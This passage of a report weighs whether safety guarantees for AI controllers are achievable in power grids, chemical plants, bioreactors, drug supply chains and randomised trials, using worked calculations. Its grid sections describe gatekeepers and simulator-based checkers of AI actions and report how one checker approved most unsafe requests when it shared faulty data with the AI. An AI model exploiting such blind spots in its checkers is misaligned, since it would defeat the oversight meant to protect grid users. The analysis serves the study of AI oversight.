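the benefit of the new details minus the cost of changing them. The bank then chooses its model knowing how applicants will respond. The solution is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist who studied games in which one side moves first. In their simulated example, ε is larger when details are cheaper to change, so refitting is least likely to settle where manipulation is easy.

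Such a model can predict how people will respond to an untried rule, which answers Lucas's objection to fitted relations. It also rules out pointless behaviour, so the proof has fewer cases to cover than if it allowed for everything. But the proof now depends on the assumed aims being right. If people want 45 litres each for a one-day cut, they store 450 m³, but if they suspect that the cut will last three days and want 135 litres each, they need 1,350 m³, which is more than the whole tank holds.

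The approach has had some success with drivers. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people bullied a simulated automated car out of its right of way, but did so less often after the car adopted a policy of punishing bullying. But on a real road, a car that must never risk a collision has few credible punishments, and other drivers can work that out.

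It is often simpler to change the rule so that people have less reason to react. The company could notify a third of the town at a time. If storing rises in proportion to the number of people notified, peak demand is 100 + 20 = 120, which the present pump can just supply. The company could also deliver drinking water during the cut, so that households need to store less. The first plan depends on neighbours in the other two thirds not hearing the news, and the second on people believing that the delivery will come. A valve that limits the town's total draw to 120 would work whatever people believe, because the limit depends only on the plumbing, but everyone would have weak pressure during the rush.

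Advocates of conservative sets are right that a proof can cover people without predicting them where something people cannot change, such as the width of a pipe, sets a limit low enough for the system to cope with. Critics have a stronger case where the limit comes from past behaviour alone, because a reaction can put people outside the set, as at 160, or force the modeller to make the set so wide that the proof permits nothing, as above 320. Many domains contain both kinds of limit, so the assessor has to check the assumptions one at a time.

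### Who could gain?

For each item on the assumption list, the assessor can ask whether anyone could gain by making it false. The people who gain need not intend any harm. Households gain by drawing more than 100 m³ an hour before a cut, a power station may earn more when electricity is short, and a shop may get more stock in a shortage by ordering double. An attacker on a computer network gains from the failure itself.

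If nobody could gain by reacting to the controller, past failure rates are reasonable evidence, provided the controller will not slowly change people's habits. If somebody could gain, the assessor needs a limit that person cannot break, a rule that removes the gain, or an estimate made with the incentive in place.

Nobody obviously gains from a stuck gauge, a burst main or a broken pump, so the probabilities for those three items on the tank's list don't need to change. The fourth item, the assumption that demand will stay between 40 and 100, was given a 0.02 chance of failing in a year to allow for heatwaves and new factories. That probability should be close to 1 in a year when the company plans to notify the whole town of a cut.

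## Electricity grids and industrial processes put through the checks

Electricity grids and industrial plants resemble the water tank more closely than the other candidate domains do. Both are governed by balances of energy or material, and engineers have controlled them automatically for decades. But each domain includes several tasks, from scheduling power stations to growing living cells, so each task has to go through the five checks (laws, measurement, actions, simulators and people) separately.

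### Power balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand plus losses at every moment. Operators judge the balance by the frequency, which is normally 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in Europe. Large generators spin in step with this frequency. When a power station fails, the remaining machines supply the missing power for a few seconds from the energy of their rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls.

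Rotational energy is proportional to the square of the speed. If the machines hold energy E at the normal frequency f₀, they hold E × (f ÷ f₀)² at frequency f, so near f₀ each hertz of slowing releases about 2E ÷ f₀. A shortfall of power P uses up that energy at the rate P, and the frequency therefore falls at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ × P ÷ (2E).

With 200 gigawatt-seconds (GW-s) of stored energy, losing 1 GW makes the frequency fall by 50 × 1 ÷ 400, or 0.125 Hz a second. British networks start cutting off customers automatically at 48.8 Hz to save the rest of the system. The last column shows how soon the frequency would reach that level if nothing replaced the lost power.

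| Power lost | Stored energy | Rate of fall | Time from 50 to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 200 GW-s | 0.125 Hz a second | 9.6 seconds |
| 1 GW | 100 GW-s | 0.25 Hz a second | 4.8 seconds |
| 2 GW | 100 GW-s | 0.5 Hz a second | 2.4 seconds |

The formula supports a proof much like the tank's. The proof assumes that the grid never loses more than 1 GW at once, that the machines hold at least 200 GW-s, and that batteries replace the whole loss within 5 seconds. Starting from 50 Hz, the frequency then falls by at most 0.625 Hz, whichever power station fails. With half the stored energy, it could fall by 1.25 Hz, to 48.75 Hz, and the proof fails. Stored energy is shrinking in many countries because solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that add no rotational energy to the grid unless their software imitates it.

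The energy balance is exact, but a modeller can still get P wrong. Many small British generators used to disconnect themselves if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz a second, because a rapid change can mean that a local line has broken. If a grid with 200 GW-s of stored energy loses 1.2 GW, the frequency falls at 0.15 Hz a second. If that makes another 0.4 GW of small generators disconnect, the rate rises to 0.2 Hz a second. Such disconnections contributed to the British blackout of 9 August 2019, in which about a million customers lost power after a lightning strike. A model that counted only the large power stations would have left out part of the loss.

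### The high-voltage network

Balancing total power is not enough, because the power also has to reach customers without overloading a line. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, give the standard equation for the power that flows into the network at each junction i:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(δᵢ − δⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(δᵢ − δⱼ)].

V is the voltage at a junction, δ is the timing of its alternating wave, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. The equation follows from circuit laws, so engineers only have to measure the properties of the lines. A companion equation covers *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but raises or lowers the voltage.

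The high-voltage (transmission) network passes the check on laws. It also passes the check on measurement, because operators meter most substations and have more readings than unknowns. They can therefore estimate the network's state by weighted least squares and detect readings that are inconsistent with the others.

Operators run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any one large piece of equipment. This is in effect a nondeterministic model. A grid with 1,000 such pieces has 1,000 cases to check, and requiring it to survive the loss of any two would add 499,500 more.

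Lucy Yu, the British government's AI champion for clean energy, recommended a different approach in *AI deployment in electricity networks*, a review published in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), the review recommends using continual estimates of the likelihood and impact of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and grid planning by 2036. This could cost less than preparing for fixed worst cases. It could also be safer, because a storm can bring down two lines at once, while the present rule treats their failures as separate events. But a guarantee would then depend on the estimated probabilities, and although there are plenty of records of single failures, there are few of the rare combinations that matter most for blackouts.

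#### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Investigations by the Spanish government and by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that the voltage had risen until protection systems disconnected generators. These disconnections raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect.

Grid operators rely partly on power stations to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. The Spanish investigation concluded that several stations required to do this absorbed less than they should have. It also found that some generators apparently disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. The companies that own the stations dispute their share of the blame and say the operator scheduled too few stations.

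On either account, the weak feature was the actions available to the operator. The operator had meters and a sound theory of voltage, but could change the voltage less than its plans assumed. The assumption list should therefore include each station's response separately, with a failure rate based on tests of that station.

Transmission network simulators calculate steady flows well but are less reliable for the first few seconds of a disturbance, when the outcome may depend on inverter software that the manufacturer keeps secret. Yu (2026), in *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, suggests training AI on simulations of extreme events such as the Iberian outage. That is a good idea as long as the simulated power stations sometimes fail to respond as the operator expects.

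### Local networks

Local networks carry power from substations to homes, and increasingly from homes back to substations. They obey the same circuit laws, but engineers know much less about what is connected to them.

A rough calculation shows how much one missing fact can matter. Electricity reaches a street on three live wires, called phases, and each house usually connects to one of them. Suppose 20 houses each export 4 kilowatts (kW) of solar power through a cable with a resistance of 0.05 ohms. The voltage at the substation end is 240 volts, and the British limit is 253 volts.

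| How the houses connect | Current on the busiest phase | Rise in voltage | Voltage at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across three phases | 116 amps | 6 volts | 246 volts |
| All on one phase | 348 amps | 17 volts | 257 volts |

The street is safe in one case and over the limit in the other, although the cable, panels and weather are the same. Network companies' records often list houses on the wrong phase. The owner may also have changed the inverter's settings or had its software updated since the settings were last registered.

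Measurement is the grid's weakest feature, even though smart meters, chargers and solar inverters produce a great deal of data. Much of that data reaches the network company late or belongs to somebody else. The European Commission (2025) lists a lack of measurement in distribution grids among the key challenges, along with limited monitoring and data that are too coarse. From about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews, Yu found that in many areas the data exist but not in a form that operators can use. Some AI applications have no real-time data on the condition of the network.

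More meters would fix part of this. A voltmeter at the far end of the street would show whether the voltage was near 246 or 257 volts without anyone having to correct the records. But that reading would not be enough to predict what will happen on the street after the next command, because that also depends on the owners and their equipment.

### People who respond to prices

A shared price signal can make households act at the same time, as the notice of a water cut did. If 200,000 cars are waiting for cheap electricity and all start charging at 7 kW at once, demand jumps by 1.4 GW. On a grid with 200 GW-s of stored energy, the frequency then starts to fall at 0.175 Hz per second, faster than after the loss of a 1 GW power station.

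Britain requires home chargers to add a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. Spreading the 1.4 GW over ten minutes turns the jump into a rise of 2.3 megawatts (MW) a second, which ordinary controls can follow. The delay works without a model of what car owners want, although owners can override it. AI agents could bring the problem back in a form that such delays do not cover. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which hundreds of agents respond to one signal at once and cause a local price anomaly that nobody can trace to a single decision.

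Customers can also exploit the rules. In 2007 a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, joined a New England scheme that paid customers for using less grid electricity than usual. The mill normally generated much of its own power. According to the US energy regulator, it ran its generators less while the scheme was measuring its usual demand, and so bought more from the grid. It then returned to its normal level of generation and collected payments for the apparent reduction. The mill settled the case in 2013 for nearly $13 million.

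The meters were accurate, but the scheme's model treated past demand as a fact about the mill when the mill could choose it. If a controller had relied on the promised reduction in an emergency, the mill could not have delivered it, because it was already using as little grid power as it could. An operator can avoid this by paying for something the customer cannot inflate, such as staying below a fixed limit. The guarantee then depends only on that limit, which the operator can enforce with a switch.

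People's behaviour therefore matters less in scheduling power stations than in controlling homes, but it still matters. Power station owners also respond to prices, and there are so few of them that one company's decision can make a difference.

### What researchers have tried

#### Oxford's SAGEflex project

ARIA funded SAGEflex, a project on local electricity networks that University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* dates from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. The team set out to develop test problems of increasing size, build software for training and comparing AI controllers on them, and extend it to work with a *gatekeeper*, ARIA's name for a program that blocks any action it cannot show to be safe. The controllers use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI systems learn by trial and error to act together. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of the laboratory that ran the project,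 says that grid operators won't adopt this kind of learning because it lacks safety guarantees.

The laboratory lists two main papers. The first, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), trained 1,000 small neural networks, each controlling one battery, heat pump or generator in one home. Central control is impractical with large numbers of devices, so each network sees only its own home's data and sends no messages to the others. It has to learn beforehand what the others are likely to do.

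During training, a program solves the power-flow equations for all three phases of a standard test network with 123 junctions. If a voltage breaks its limit, the program calculates how much each device contributed and adjusts its neural network accordingly. Solving the equations is slow, so the method reuses each result for several adjustments, keeping the new actions close to those that produced it. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than comparable methods. In tests on new data, the method had among the lowest costs and the fewest or smallest violations.

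The battery's capacity limit is one of the easy parts of the problem to guarantee. In the model, stored energy at the next step equals stored energy now plus the power times its efficiency times the length of the step. The battery stops charging when it is full, so no command from the neural network can overfill it. The efficiency is a relation fitted to measurements of real batteries.

The voltage limits have no such protection. Training reduces violations but does not rule them out, and since the homes don't communicate, nothing in the method checks the combined effect of 1,000 actions before they happen. A gatekeeper could give each home a fixed share of the network's capacity. If a substation can carry 2 MW and serves 1,000 homes, each home could use up to 2 kW without any risk of overloading it. But a car charger needs 7 kW, so this rule would forbid charging at full speed even when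 all the neighbours' cars were away. Larger shares would need communication between homes or a proven limit on how many will draw power at the same time.

Zhou and colleagues also assume that whoever trains the controllers has a correct model of the network, but for local networks there often isn't one. They set aside how to measure customers' usual demand, which the paper mill exploited for profit. These simplifications are sensible in a paper about learning, but anyone making a safety claim about a real street would have to remove them first.

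The second paper uses AI data centres to steady the grid's frequency. A controller lowers the power limit on graphics chips when the grid is short of power and raises it when there is plenty. Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC* says grid operators need this kind of response in less than a second, within a tight tolerance. Zhou's slides, *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres*, show one chip, and then a group of 50, following a rapidly changing target with updates every half second. At 0.125 Hz a second, the frequency moves only about 0.06 Hz between updates.

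This is the more promising task for a guarantee. A power limit is a simple action, meters can measure the result at once, and the data centre has a contract to deliver it. But 50 chips control a few tens of kilowatts at most, whereas replacing a lost power station takes around a million kilowatts. Limiting an idle chip saves no power, and thousands of chips running one training job may all pause at the same time. The guarantee would need a measured minimum reduction for the whole data centre, because good results from 50 chips can't simply be scaled up.

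Both papers are about better control, and neither provides a gatekeeper with a proof. The control problem remains difficult even without proofs. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which several AI controllers manage a grid by changing its connections and the output of its generators. Current methods struggled when the controllers had partial information, long-term goals and hard physical limits.

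#### Language models with a simulator as the checker

Zhang and colleagues gave the planning to a language model. One agent reads the state of the network and lists overloaded lines, bad voltages and disconnected junctions. A planning agent proposes a series of actions, preferring switch changes, then battery use, then cuts to demand. A third agent carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the network, and a fourth approves it if it removes the violations without causing new ones. Otherwise the system undoes the changes and plans again. A fifth agent writes an explanation.

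The researchers tested the method on standard networks, including some with 30 and 69 junctions, and report that it removed violations better than the methods they compared it with. They describe the work as exploratory. The simulator catches many bad plans that a language model alone would miss. But like most simulators, it covers only one case at a time, so a plan that clears all the violations at 3 p.m. can cause new ones when a cloud reduces solar output at 3:10.

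The simulator can also be no more accurate than its records. A checker called TwinGridShield let through no action that broke its own rule, but Xia (2026) notes in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that it accepted 30% of unsafe actions when the recorded line capacities were 20% too high. In Xia's own test, several checkers assessed 1,654 requests for solar owners to export more power. When the AI and the checker relied on the same faulty data, a standard checker approved 95% of the unsafe requests, while one that also used independent meter readings approved 3.1%.

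The test requests were deliberately close to the limit, so 95% is not an estimate of how often such a checker would fail in ordinary use. The comparison is still the best evidence here about what local networks need. An independent voltmeter improved safety more than a check by a simulator using the same data as the AI could, because the AI and the simulator made the same mistakes. A simulator of a local network may therefore look ready to serve as a world model but only reproduce the errors in the register.

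### How far the operators have got

Grid companies use AI mostly to forecast and advise. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, says AI moved from early pilots to increasing operational use in the year to May 2026. NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes Volta, the national system operator's prototype for supporting control room decisions.

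The pressure to automate is growing. According to the UK government, the number of instructions the control room issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. The government also warns that human operators may remain responsible for decisions they can no longer examine, and suggests running new systems alongside the old ones before gradually handing over control. Such a trial would also collect data that a world model needs, but while the new system only gives advice, the data won't show how the grid responds to its actions.

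Forecasting has produced the clearest benefit. Xinhua reports that the company Open Climate Fix halved the error of solar forecasts for the system operator by combining weather forecasts, satellite images and live readings, saving £30 million a year in reserve power. A better forecast also makes a guarantee easier to give, because it narrows the range of solar output the guarantee has to cover. If the operator has to allow for output being 1 GW below the forecast instead of 2 GW, it can keep the same margin with 1 GW less in reserve. But output has to stay within the smaller range on unusual days too, and halving the average error does not ensure that.

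Operators are much further from letting AI act alone. Yu found that running a grid by probabilities, decentralising its control and automating its operation were "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world". One of the four areas of recommendation in Yu's September review is clear rules for increasing autonomy, and Xinhua says the review also proposes a national centre for testing AI tools. Many companies have yet to take the earlier step of keeping records. An expert told Wilden (2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*) that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without those records, a company cannot tell after an incident which assumption failed, so it cannot revise the assumption list.

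### Heat exchangers and chemical reactors

Factories have a great advantage over grids because a fence separates them from most of the people who might react to the controller. The owner can meter the raw materials that come in and the products that go out.

A heat exchanger passes heat from a hot liquid to a cold one through a metal wall. If 1 kilogram a second of hot water enters at 80°C and leaves at 60°C, it gives up about 84 kW. If no heat escapes, 2 kilograms a second of cold water entering at 20°C must leave at 30°C. If the thermometer at the cold water's outlet shows 27°C, then 25 kW is missing, and either heat is escaping or an instrument is wrong. The identity serves as a runtime monitor here, as it did for the tank.

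The formula for how fast heat crosses the wall is fitted to data, and it changes as scale builds up on the metal. We need it to guarantee that the cold water will always reach 30°C, but not to guarantee that the water will never leave hotter than 80°C, because heat doesn't flow from a colder liquid to a hotter one.

A chemical reactor that produces heat is more demanding. Many reactions roughly double in speed with each 10°C rise, while a cooling system removes heat in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. In a made-up example, the reaction produces 100 kW at 80°C, and the coolant is at 70°C.

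| Temperature | Heat from the reaction | Heat removed, clean cooler | Heat removed, cooler 10% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75°C | 71 kW | 50 kW | 45 kW |
| 80°C | 100 kW | 100 kW | 90 kW |
| 85°C | 141 kW | 150 kW | 135 kW |
| 90°C | 200 kW | 200 kW | 180 kW |
| 95°C | 283 kW | 250 kW | 225 kW |

With a clean cooler, the reactor settles at 80°C. If something warms it to 85°C, the cooler removes more heat than the reaction produces, and the temperature comes back down. Any temperature up to 90°C is safe, and above that the reactor heats up faster and faster. With a cooler that is 10% weaker, the reaction produces more heat than the cooler removes at every temperature, so the reactor runs away even from 80°C. A model whose equations all have the right form can therefore predict a safe range that doesn't exist if its fitted value for the cooler's strength is slightly too high.

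Engineers can often avoid relying on that number by limiting the ingredients. Suppose the vessel holds 5,000 kg of liquid, each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and the operator adds the reactive ingredient in doses of 100 kg, waiting for each to react. If a kilogram of the ingredient releases 3,000 kilojoules, then the largest possible rise from one dose, even with no cooling, is

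(100 × 3,000) ÷ (5,000 × 2) = 30°C.

A reactor at 80°C can therefore reach 110°C at most. If the mixture is stable up to 130°C, it is safe, and the proof no longer depends on the reaction rate or the state of the cooler. It still assumes that the dose is really 100 kg, that the previous dose has reacted and that no impurity starts a different reaction. A feed tank that holds no more than 100 kg enforces the dose limit. Adding the material in separate doses makes the process slower.

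Heat exchangers and reactors do well on most of the other checks. Instruments report temperature, pressure and flow within seconds. The controller acts through a few valves and pumps with known limits. Shutting the feed is a useful fallback, but it leaves the ingredients already in the vessel, which is another reason to keep the doses small. Simulators are good for normal operation but hard to check under the conditions that lead to a runaway, because plants avoid those conditions and so have few records of them. People affect the process mainly as operators and maintenance crews, who may skip a cleaning or override an alarm. The assumption list can include measured rates for both.

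### Bioreactors

A bioreactor is a tank in which living cells make a product, such as a protein drug. From outside it looks like a chemical reactor, with the same pumps, valves and thermometers, and the same balances apply. For example, all the carbon that enters as sugar must either leave as carbon dioxide or remain in the cells, the product, the waste or the unused sugar.

The balance does not determine how the carbon divides among these. For that, modellers commonly use an equation that the biologist Jacques Monod proposed in the 1940s. If X is the mass of cells and S the concentration of food, X grows at a rate of μX, where

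μ = μₘₐₓ × S ÷ (K + S).

With plenty of food, μ approaches its maximum, μₘₐₓ. K is the food concentration at which growth runs at half that speed. Both numbers are fitted to experiments and vary with the cell type, the temperature and the ingredients of the food. No conservation law requires growth to follow this curve. In a long run, the fitted numbers can also change for a reason that doesn't apply to the water tank. Cells that devote fewer resources to making the drug may divide faster and gradually take over.

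A small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the predicted mass. If the model uses a growth rate of 0.030 an hour when the real rate is 0.027, it predicts 37 times the starting mass after five days with plenty of food, but the tank contains 26 times. If the operator measures the cells and corrects the model every day, the error stays within about 7%. Mass balances are more useful for measuring the cells than for predicting them, because the operator can work out the cells' activity from the oxygen they use, which is the oxygen going in minus the oxygen coming out.

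Product quality is harder to measure. A protein drug can contain the right chain of amino acids but have the wrong sugars attached, which may change how well it works. Laboratories usually test samples for such faults, and some results arrive only after the run has ended. A standard test for contamination by microbes takes 14 days. The controller may have temperature and acidity readings every second, but those are proxies for quality, and their relation to quality is also fitted to data.

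This rules out a strong guarantee that every batch will be good. A guarantee that no bad batch will reach a patient is more realistic, because the manufacturer can store each batch until the tests are finished and destroy it if it fails. That guarantee depends on how often the tests miss a fault and on whether the sample represents the batch, not on the growth model. A grid operator can't hold electricity back for testing, because customers use it at the moment it is generated.

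Testing batches late in the process makes AI control of bioreactors much safer to try, but whether that control is profitable still depends on the growth model. If an AI ruins one batch in five and the tests catch the bad batches, nobody is harmed, but no manufacturer would keep using the AI.

ARIA is also funding work by the University of Birmingham and the drug maker AstraZeneca. University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* gives the project's dates as 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027 and lists no publications, so the work has not yet added evidence for or against.

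The verdicts below apply to the tasks as described here. For people, "has it" means that little depends on anyone reacting to the controller.

| Feature | Balancing the high-voltage grid | Controlling home batteries and chargers | Heat exchanger or chemical reactor | Bioreactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Has it | In part | Has it for energy limits, in part for reaction rates | In part |
| Measurement | Has it | Only appears to | Has it | In part |
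| Actions | In part | In part | Has it | Has it |
| Simulators | In part | Only appears to | In part | In part |
| People | In part | Only appears to | Has it | Has it |

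## Supply chains and clinical trials put through the checks

A warehouse can be modelled with the same equation as the water tank. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, losses and expired goods. Companies have used computers to optimise stock levels and delivery routes for decades, so a new controller has a baseline to beat. The main difference is that the tank's operator can increase the inflow by switching on a pump, while a warehouse manager has to ask another firm for goods.

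Clinical trials look less promising than supply chains because nobody can work out from physics what a new drug will do in a human body. They can still offer one strong guarantee that doesn't require a model of the body.

### A guarantee that depends on a delivery promise

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses between 10 and 40 packs of a drug a day. Each morning it orders enough to bring the packs on its shelf, plus those already on order, up to a fixed total S. The supplier delivers every order within L days. Everything on order this morning will therefore be on the shelf L days from now, and by the end of that day the hospital can have used at most 40 × (L + 1) packs. The pharmacy always has at least

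S − 40 × (L + 1)

packs left. If deliveries take at most 5 days, S = 240 is enough. If they can take 12 days, S has to be 520.

The bookkeeping is exact as long as someone counts the packs correctly and nobody steals any. The delivery time is what another company has promised, and a supplier can't deliver on time if its warehouse is empty.

Allowing for longer delays may be impractical. Suppose the packs expire after 30 days, and the hospital uses only 10 a day for a while. With S = 240, the shelf never holds more than 24 days' supply. With S = 520 and deliveries that take the full 12 days, it holds about 400 packs, or 40 days' supply, after each delivery, so some expire. Pharmacies can't keep any reserve of a treatment made from a patient's own cells.

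### What the SAILS interviews found

ARIA funded a project called SAILS to study AI for supply chains, mainly those of companies that make medicines. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes the project's work in 2025, which included more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. Staff at HASH, a start-up that is building software for this purpose, wrote the report.

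Lack of access to usable data was the most consistent barrier. Some factory machines store their data only locally, and companies restrict what outsiders may see. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share data for contractual, technical or commercial reasons. Much of the reasoning behind important decisions, such as how planners weigh risks and when they make exceptions to a rule, is known only to experts.

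HASH sells a platform for combining scattered data, so it has an interest in finding that scattered data are the problem. The report also does not give the number of interviewees who mentioned each barrier. Better software cannot make a supplier share its data, so the finding about suppliers goes against HASH's interest and is more convincing.

The team generated synthetic data to build prototypes without companies' confidential records. Such data helps find software faults but provides little information about real supply chains. According to the report, validating a solution for a particular customer still requires that customer's own data.

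An existing planning tool alone is too weak a baseline for judging a controller. Production schedules often use standard production and transport times that differ from the real ones. Planners correct the results by hand, for instance when the pandemic years distort a forecast or the system doesn't yet include a new tariff. The baseline should be the tool plus the planner, because a controller that beats the tool alone may still do worse than the company does now. Many interviewees wanted people to approve and edit an AI's decisions in the near term, rather than full automation.

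### From refrigerated boxes to ten-year plans

Keeping medicines cold during transport is the use case closest to physics. Suppose a medicine must stay between 2 and 8°C, and its insulated box contains 10 kg of a coolant that melts at 5°C. Each kilogram absorbs 200,000 joules as it melts, and heat leaks into the box at 0.5 watts per degree of difference. The coolant then lasts

(10 × 200,000) ÷ (0.5 × (outside temperature − 5)) seconds.

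That is 56 hours at 25°C, 37 hours at 35°C and 28 hours at 45°C. A journey that takes less than 28 hours and never gets hotter than 45°C is therefore safe if the box is undamaged. The controller can use a thermometer to detect when the box is warming too fast, then choose another route or put the box in a cold store. The controller can't do either while the box is on an aircraft, and customs clearance times vary widely between countries.

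It is therefore hard to guarantee that every shipment arrives usable. But the company can hold back any shipment whose temperature record shows a breach until an expert has assessed it, as manufacturers do with untested batches from a bioreactor. ARIA's report also requires the system to always detect breaches correctly. No sensor is that reliable, and a badly placed one could miss a warm spot in the box, so a real specification would need to set a permitted rate of missed breaches.

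Responding to a shortage is much harder to model. The controller might pay for faster transport, move stock between countries, or ship medicines while staff are still reviewing their quality. A verifier can check each plan against written rules, such as approved routes and storage limits, but whether the plan prevents a shortage depends on how suppliers, hauliers and customers react. There are few records of past responses and the reasons for them.

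For capacity planning, which covers the next five to ten years, the report says AI can offer only probability estimates that depend on the assumptions. It suggests expanding high, middle and low demand forecasts into many more scenarios for training. This could reveal that a plan fails under small changes, but thousands of variations on three forecasts add no new evidence about demand in 2035. Feedback is also slow, because a company learns only after years whether it needed a new factory.

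The report's second safety requirement for this task contains a mistake. As printed, it requires significant investment in extra supply "which is not required". The requirement was presumably meant to prevent this waste, but a verifier would enforce it as written, so people must check specifications.

### Why buyers inflate their orders

Suppose ten hospitals each need 100 packs of a drug a month, but the supplier has only 800. It shares them out in proportion to each hospital's order.

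| Orders | Total ordered | A hospital that inflates its order gets | A hospital that orders 100 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten order 100 | 1,000 | – | 80 |
| One orders 130, nine order 100 | 1,030 | 101 | 78 |
| All ten order 200 | 2,000 | 80 | – |

Any hospital gains by ordering more than it needs, but when they all do it, none of them gains and demand appears to have doubled. If the supplier expands to make 2,000 packs a month, the shortage ends, the hospitals go back to ordering 100 each, and half the packs are left over. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed this behaviour in 1997 as one cause of the "bullwhip effect", in which orders vary more than sales.

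Checking the order records and the stock equation would not reveal that buyers are inflating their orders, because the records are accurate and the equation holds throughout. A controller could make the inflation worse by sending scarce stock wherever the reported shortfall is largest, which rewards hospitals for exaggerating. ARIA's report includes outstanding and expected orders in its model of disruptions, but does not discuss whether buyers might inflate them.

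The supplier can remove most of the incentive to inflate orders by dividing packs according to past purchases. Each hospital then gets 80 packs, whatever it orders. A hospital could still buy extra packs in normal months to raise its future share, but that costs money, whereas inflating an order may cost nothing. The rule's drawback is that a hospital with a sudden outbreak gets no more than its past purchases allow.

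These are the verdicts for three supply-chain tasks, in the same terms as for grids and factories:

| Feature | Keeping a shipment cold | Responding to a shortage | Planning capacity for 5–10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Has it | Only appears to | Only appears to |
| Measurement | Has it | Only appears to | In part |
| Actions | In part | Only appears to | Lacks it |
| Simulators | In part | Only appears to | Only appears to |
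| People | In part | Lacks it | Lacks it |

Capacity planning lacks suitable actions because a factory takes years to build and the company can't easily undo the decision.

### The guarantee that comes from drawing lots

A randomised trial assigns patients at random to the new drug or to something else, often a dummy pill. A *false positive* is a trial that appears to show an effect when the drug has none.

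If researchers draw lots to choose which four of eight patients get a drug, there are 70 possible choices. If the drug does nothing for anyone and four patients recover, those four would have recovered anyway, and the chance that the lots picked exactly them was 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Researchers who claim success only when all four treated patients recover and no one else does will therefore claim that a useless drug works at most 1.4% of the time.

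The calculation uses no facts about the disease, the drug or the patients. Nobody has to estimate its probabilities, because they come from lots the researchers draw themselves. Larger trials work the same way. The researchers compare the real result with the results other draws would have given if the drug had no effect, and claim an effect only if theirs is among the most extreme 5%. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 5% whatever the drug does, since a positive result isn't false if the drug has an effect.

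*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) introduces a language for writing trial designs in a form that Lean, a proof checker, can verify. One example design has 50 patients in each group and uses Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success rates. Lean verified that its false-positive rate is at most 5%, whatever recovery rate the two groups share.

The unknown rate drops out of the proof. Suppose each of N patients recovers independently with probability p. Every particular pattern with t recoveries then has the same probability, pᵗ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ. Once the total t is known, all such patterns are equally likely, so the chance that k of the recoveries fall in a drug group of n patients is

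C(n, k) × C(N − n, t − k) ÷ C(N, t),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This formula doesn't contain p.

### Testing the data more than once

Researchers often want to check a trial's results early so that they can stop once the answer is clear. If the drug is useless, and they test the results after each fifth of the patients and claim success the first time a result is significant at the 5% level, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but it is lower because each test includes the patients from earlier tests.

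| Rule for five equally spaced tests | Level of each test | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | About 14% |
| Union bound | 1% | At most 5% |
| Pocock's rule, which allows for the overlap | About 1.6% | About 5% |

The union bound is simple, but it makes real effects harder to detect. When Manathunga changed the 50-patient example to allow stopping at any time, without saying how the researchers would decide, StatClaim no longer gave a guarantee. It reported that the justification was missing, not that the design was wrong.

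Researchers can also use a method that lets them check the results as often as they like. Suppose they enrol patients in pairs and toss a coin to decide who in each pair gets the drug. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 when the patient on the drug does better, and halve it when the other patient does. If the drug is useless, each result is equally likely, so the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The same argument limits the risk in a supermartingale certificate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) is about monitoring trials with scores of this kind.

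### What can still go wrong

A randomised trial still needs a list of assumptions. Staff who can guess the next patient's assignment may steer healthier patients towards the drug. Patients who know they are taking it may report feeling better. A company that profits from a positive result could measure twenty outcomes and report only the best one. If the drug is useless and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Publishing the analysis plan before the trial starts makes such selective reporting much easier to detect.

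Dropout can also break the guarantee. Suppose 100 patients take a useless drug, another 100 take a dummy pill, and half of each group would recover. If 20 patients who would not have recovered leave the drug group because of side effects, 50 of the remaining 80 recover, or 63%, against 50% in the other group. An analyst can try every possible outcome for the missing patients and claim success only if the test passes each time. This restores the guarantee without a model of why people leave, but if many do, the trial may be unable to succeed.

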